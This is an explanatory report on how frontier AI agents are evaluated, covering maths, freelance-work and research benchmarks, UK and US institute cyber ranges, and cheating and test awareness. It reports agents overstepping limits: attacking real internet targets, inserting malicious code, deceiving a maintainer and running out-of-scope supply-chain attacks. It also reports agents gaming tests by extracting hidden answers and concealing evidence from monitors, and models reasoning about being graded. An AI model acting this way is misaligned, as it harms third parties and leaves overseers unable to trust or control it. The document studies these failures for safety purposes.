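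In mathematics, an answer can be checked even if nobody has solved the problem before. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof, so no expert has to judge the argument. People must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

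Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark gives each model one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, so a full run costs at most $20,400. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that Erdős problems had already become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability, and that the benchmark was meant to add rigour. In the first evaluation, which covered five AI systems, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Unlike a company's announcement of a solved problem, this score also counts the 66 problems Astra failed to solve.

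The score applies only to one attempt at a fixed cost. By late October 2026, after about three months, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by AI systems. At least some of the problems could therefore be solved with more effort or a different approach. Astra's two solutions are good evidence that an agent can produce new mathematics without step-by-step direction. But Bloom had chosen the questions, and Lean could confirm the answers, so the test did not cover deciding which question is worth asking or when an unproven result is good enough to publish.

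### Paid projects and acceptable code

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and 46 co-authors, 2025) introduced a broader test based on real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and web development. It has 240 projects across 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

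The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17% in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the three newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the models may not account for the whole increase.

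Even Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. METR's time horizons might lead a casual reader to expect a much better result, since the leading models can finish week-long software tasks, according to published accounts. Much of the difference may come from the type of work. Many of the freelance projects involve drawings, three-dimensional models, video or sound. An agent that writes excellent code may fail on these more from poor perception, such as being unable to tell that a staircase looks wrong, than from poor judgement or endurance.

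Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on these benchmarks rise. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

In software, automatic tests and people can score the same piece of work. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real faults and requests from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its change to the code satisfies the project's automatic tests. A project's maintainers also decide whether a change is fit to include. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests,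 because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions.

Time horizons depend heavily on whether success means passing tests or being accepted by maintainers. If maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, an agent could never have more than 50% of its solutions accepted, even if it passed every test, and its 50% horizon based on acceptance would fall to almost nothing. The real rejection rate probably varies with the length and kind of task, so no single correction can turn a horizon based on tests into one based on acceptance. Many rejected changes may also need only small repairs. If a maintainer only has to spend ten minutes renaming variables, the agent has still saved them most of the work. But if the change makes the program harder to extend, the maintainer may have to start again.

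### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues moved further from automatic scoring with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked members of the papers' author teams to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data has drifted from the data that a model for tables relies on.

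Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 of credit for running the model, a separate budget for graphics processors, a virtual computer and web access. People intervened to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable version of each paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented processors that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven study co-authors who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The co-authors' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance had been 30%.

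Both agents started with ideas that resembled the authors' early approaches, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small and unconvincing tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, said that drawing this conclusion from a few failed signals was "a huge leap".

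Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent found a real data set that had changed over time or between settings, while the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial changes. It still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, whereas both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of theirs unspent. The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures.

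Two research questions are a very small sample, however, and both came from papers written for a selective conference, where originality matters more than in much everyday AI development. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the study's design and how they interpreted the results. They published the expert reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

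Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness, but Newsroom America does not define the bar. It also does not give the number of designs, the human scores or the size of the gap on philosophical arguments. The account supports the claim that models have improved at designing evaluations, but it gives no basis for a growth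 rate like those for time horizons. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Missing judgement, missing context or strict graders

Agents may do worse under human assessment because they lack judgement, because they lack information a human worker would have, or because the graders apply a standard that people would often fail too. The cause matters in practice because better instructions could supply missing information but might do little for an agent that cannot tell a serious flaw from a trivial one.

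To measure strictness, graders would have to assess human and AI work without knowing which was which. Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, bias is unlikely to have decided the outcome. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also had access to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper and the conference's review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the graders' objections, including that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

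The AI reviews are weaker support than they may seem. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the reviewer recognized their flaws or would have rejected any paper. A different reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight.

Strict grading cannot easily explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, because the professionals' work remained the standard throughout. It could help explain why scores are still low. If a second professional did the same projects, evaluators would probably prefer the first one's work on some of them, so 100% is not a realistic estimate of human performance. Maintainers likewise reject code written by people, so only the difference between the rejection rates for agents and people would show how far agents fall short.

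Missing context is a more plausible explanation for some of the code results. A project's conventions may exist only in old discussions and its maintainers' habits, and a skilled programmer who had just joined would break some of them too. If missing context is the main problem, agents should do much better once they have the conventions in writing or receive a round of comments. Missing context would explain poorly structured code less well.

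The research agents knew the review criteria, received repeated criticism, and could check their remaining time and money at any moment. But earlier instructions can lose their effect in long runs, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the harness periodically condenses the record of the run. Kirgis and colleagues think this is why the agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. The fault in OpenClaw also forced 14 resets in the run on tables and five in the run on personas, and the agents lost accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets affected the results, since the two papers had similar weaknesses. But the run with more resets also received the lower score, and two runs are too few to rule out an effect.

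The best evidence of poor judgement is how the agents used the criticism they received. The AI reviews listed fundamental flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important, narrowing their claims and adding caveats in response. Neither agent started over, although each could have given a fresh copy of the model the original question without the history of failed attempts. The test may have contributed to this behaviour, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early belief.

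METR's philosophy task comes closer to isolating judgement, because a reader can assess much of an argument from its text alone. Its weakness is that philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is. If a model's scores differ from an expert's, the model may have missed a flaw, or its scores may reflect a defensible minority view.

The length of the work alone does not explain the failures. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw built and released an iPhone app without human help. Agents also fail at some work that is easier to check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though software tests can check much of that code.

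## Evaluations by government institutes

Academic researchers mostly test AI models that the public can already use, while government institutes often receive models before release, with some safeguards switched off. The institutes concentrate on skills that could endanger the public, such as breaking into computer networks. One of the most active is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It depends on developers' goodwill for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

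Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also tests models by agreement with their developers. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The website PixelMind AI adds that developers will supply versions with weaker safeguards and that some tests may take place in classified settings.

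AISI describes its methods and scores in blog posts and technical reports. CAISI has published assessments of individual models and examples of cheating that it found by searching its old transcripts. Less is public about a scheme in which companies can submit models for up to 30 days of government cyber review before release. The Center for AI Safety reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details.

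### The Last Ones, a 32-step attack

In one of its two types of cyber test, AISI gives an agent narrow tasks that each require it to find and use a weakness in a self-contained system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

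A real intrusion combines many such skills over hours or days, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The agent starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and produce.

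In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

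Six successes look like twice the ability of three, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying success rates are compatible with a small number of results:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten give an interval of 11% to 60%, and six in ten give 31% to 83%. A model with a constant 45% success rate could easily have produced both results.

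Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. Dividing those nine at random between two sets of ten attempts would give the later checkpoint six or more about 18% of the time, so the counts do not establish that the model improved. With 40 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be 18% to 45% and 45% to 74%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

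Other results make improvement more likely than the counts alone suggest. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the later checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures are weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

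Small differences in reliability at each step also compound over a long chain of steps. If an agent had the same chance of success at every step and could not retry, it would need to pass each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of attempts at The Last Ones, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. Real agents can retry, so the relationship is less strict, but a modest gain in reliability can still greatly change the number of completed attacks. The average number of steps completed is therefore a useful second measure, because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got.

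### Cyber time horizons

AISI uses the narrow tasks to calculate a time horizon for cyber work, by much the same method as METR. Human experts have attempted more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. It usually reports the 80% horizon and limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

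In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

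The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results for the same period. The two organisations use different tasks, so a fault in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain the trend. However, both rely on uncertain human completion times for their longest tasks.

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. As with METR's older suite, the best models now fail too rarely for the suite to measure the upper limit of their ability.

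Without a limit on tokens, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a cyber horizon. But the limit makes models look weaker than they are, especially recent ones, which gain the most from more tokens. AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Cyber horizons measured under the limit are best read as comparisons between models on a small token budget.

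The institutes have also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, so the gap was wider for long attacks than for individual skills.

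CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the leading American models. A joint evaluation by the two institutes found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills. If gaps of this size persist, restricting access to a dangerous closed model delays the spread of its abilities by months rather than years.

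### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

After testing Mythos Preview, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research networks and many of the protections that a careful business would use. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research network, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

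AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline is the time of the fastest run, and the median run took about three times as long.

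A small number of runs is enough to establish a difference here, unlike with the two Mythos checkpoints. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, randomly dividing the results between the models would give it all three failures and GPT-6.2 Astra all twelve successes only once in 455 times. Help Net Security also reports that the newer models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

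It is less clear how well the result applies to a real company. A set-up error let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. A real network could be harder or easier to attack, because cloud services may add protection, while old, neglected equipment often gives an intruder more ways in.

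The largest omission was a security team. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. In a real company, staff might disconnect a machine or reset passwords partway through, and the agent would have to start again or do more to avoid detection.

Speed matters much more when defenders are watching for attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would escape notice 11% of the time, while one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's would do so 45% of the time. The two models have almost identical scores on Zero Energy, but the faster one could succeed four times as often against this team.

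Many organisations have no security team monitoring their networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The test is therefore more informative about companies with sound technical protections but nobody monitoring their networks than about a bank whose staff monitor its network day and night.

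AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. The result is therefore a lower bound on their skill on the range, but not on their success rate against real companies, where defenders could reduce it to far below 100%.

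Evidence from real products is more mixed. The private testing company Irregular sets agents challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category. An agent that always takes over one simulated network can therefore still fail against most of the difficult targets in real products.

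### The component skills of self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. AISI's RepliBench, a benchmark from spring 2025, divides this ability into obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a protected system, installing them on another machine, and keeping the copy running. On 15 of 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, because a 7% chance of success on each try is enough to meet it if tries are independent.

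An agent that succeeds at each part of the copying may still fail at the whole task, for the same reason that agents complete a long attack less often than any one of its steps. Testing the parts separately also doesn't measure whether an agent can stay hidden from people who are trying to stop the copying.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found early signs of abilities related to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions. None of the models showed harmful behaviour spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Both results predate Mythos Preview and Astra, whose stronger cyber skills would probably help with at least some parts of self-replication. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes a benchmark for escaping sandboxes but no newer post on self-replication, so current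 models may be considerably closer to full self-replication than the published scores suggest.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

AISI's observation that models did not spontaneously cause harm held for about seven months. In July 2026 its staff ran seven models 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had to attack the simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents live internet access to download tools, but it had not told them how they could and could not use that access.

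AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the activity.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. This average combines models that behaved very differently. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for that model:

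| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11–35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5–15%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by Mythos 5. Because agents built on one another's work, the nine runs provide less information than nine independent runs would.

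In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. The error may have encouraged unsanctioned actions, but some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had designed the exercise to measure capability, so there was no comparison group with clear rules about internet use. The results show that such behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few tasks involve breaking into anything.

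An agent might also have acted as it did because it mistook real people for part of a simulation. In October, AISI investigated this by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and letting it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In separate runs, they asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful. Its answer was often yes, although it had gone ahead when left to continue.

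These experiments make an innocent misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, because giving the model better information about the target did not change what it did. Its written reasoning still included the wrong conclusion that the target was simulated. But every run began from a summary in which the attack was already under way, so the experiments tested whether Mythos 5 would stop an attack and did not measure how often it would start one. Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

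AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how staff design the tests. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access. This is safer for the public but makes the tests less like the work of a human attacker, who can look things up and download tools.

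### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

A simulation lets testers observe the same kind of behaviour without endangering anyone. AISI used one to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the model's cyber safeguards off. The agents had to carry out a security test with a limited scope. AISI counted how often they instead completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the software was outside the test's scope.

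GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The first two percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the actual counts, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

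A higher rate can reflect greater skill as well as a greater tendency to attack, so the results could look the same if Sol had tried as often as Astra but failed more often. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that skill does not fully explain the difference.

AISI rewrote the instructions to state more clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. AISI's setup replied automatically with an instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm refusal might have prevented some of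 these attacks, so the attack rate partly depends on AISI's choice of reply.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of the simulation. AISI also based the scenario on earlier incidents, which makes the test efficient at finding a known kind of failure but means that the 29.2% rate comes from a situation where that failure was likely. The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute figure. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

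Agents can also exceed their authority because an outsider takes control of them. NIST reports on a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. With about 19,000 attempts per model, even an agent that resisted 99.99% of them would fail about twice. The number of successful attacks is therefore a better measure of a model's security than whether any attack succeeded. That number differed sharply between models and was not consistently lower for more capable ones, so a company cannot assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

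### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together published research from many institutions. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The report covers far more evidence than any single institute could produce, but it is not wholly separate from the work of AISI, which coordinated the 2024 interim edition.

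The 2026 edition appeared in February, two months before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The edition's judgement about cyber ability is therefore out of date, and AISI has since observed agents deceiving real people without being instructed to. Neither development shows that an agent could keep operating after people tried to stop it, which is the central requirement for loss of control. In July, AISI's staff ended all the runs, isolated the machines involved, and found no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox.

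## Cheating, test awareness and test conditions

AISI's cyber scores depend partly on how many tokens it allows and which safeguards it switches off. Every other test of agents involves similar choices. An agent can score above its true ability by finding an answer instead of working it out. It can score below its ability because a task is faulty, the harness discards useful information or the budget runs out. An agent that recognises it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

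### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the estimated horizon depended on how it scored those runs:

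| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

An invented example shows how a scoring rule alone can move the horizon this much. An agent makes twelve runs at tasks that take people 16 hours. It passes four properly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded, and 67% if cheating counts as success. These rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 16 and 51 hours in METR's formula with a steepness of 0.6, which is close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate produces a tenfold change in the horizon.

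METR's actual fit uses tasks of many lengths, and the scoring rule also affects which lengths have useful data. If cheating counts as success, the 50% point is far beyond the longest tasks, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With those runs discarded, the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

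Each rule is also biased. Scoring a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent may have been able to do the task properly and just taken the shorter route. Discarding these runs can overstate it, because agents probably cheat more when they are stuck, which would make the discarded tasks harder than the rest. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means. Even the 11.3-hour figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed would have raised it.

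METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview.

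Testers can avoid choosing between these rules by closing the shortcut and repeating the test. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, Claude Opus 4.8 originally passed 87.1% of the tasks, but it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. Counting those solutions as failures would lower the score to about 32%. The model scored 73.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

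Opus 4.8 could therefore solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. The strict rule would have understated its score by 41 percentage points, while the lenient rule overstated it by 14. This may not be true of METR's longest tasks, where a shortcut is more likely to replace work that the agent could not do.

### Cheating rates

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents that share as a minimum. At that rate, an agent that appeared to pass 60% of such tasks would have passed at most about 50% without cheating.

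AISI measured cheating as a share of all runs, including failed ones, so its figures are not directly comparable with METR's. It gave five models cyber tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

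CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, showed much larger differences. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models, and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and harness prompts affects how often agents cheat. A cheating rate therefore describes a model only under the instructions it was tested with.

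The ranking of two models can change between tests. The July intrusion, which began as an attempt to do well in an evaluation, prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether models exceed their intended scope on difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than Sol. Training may have removed the behaviour OpenAI tested for but not related behaviour, or the results may differ because the tests used different instructions and kinds of target.

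A falling rate of detected cheating can also be misleading, because the detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If a model cheats in 20% of runs and monitors catch 80% of those cases, the detected rate is 16%. If its successor cheats just as often but hides it better, so that monitors catch only 40% of cases, the detected rate falls to 8%.

Some evidence suggests that models hide what they have done. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it,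 since they might have learned to evade detection.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can pass such a test by working out what the testers want to see. Researchers usually detect awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. During reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced awareness that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that the training contained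 no alignment tasks.

On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout, but it counted only remarks about alignment tests, so the model could still have been aware that it was being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model speculated in its reasoning about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work.

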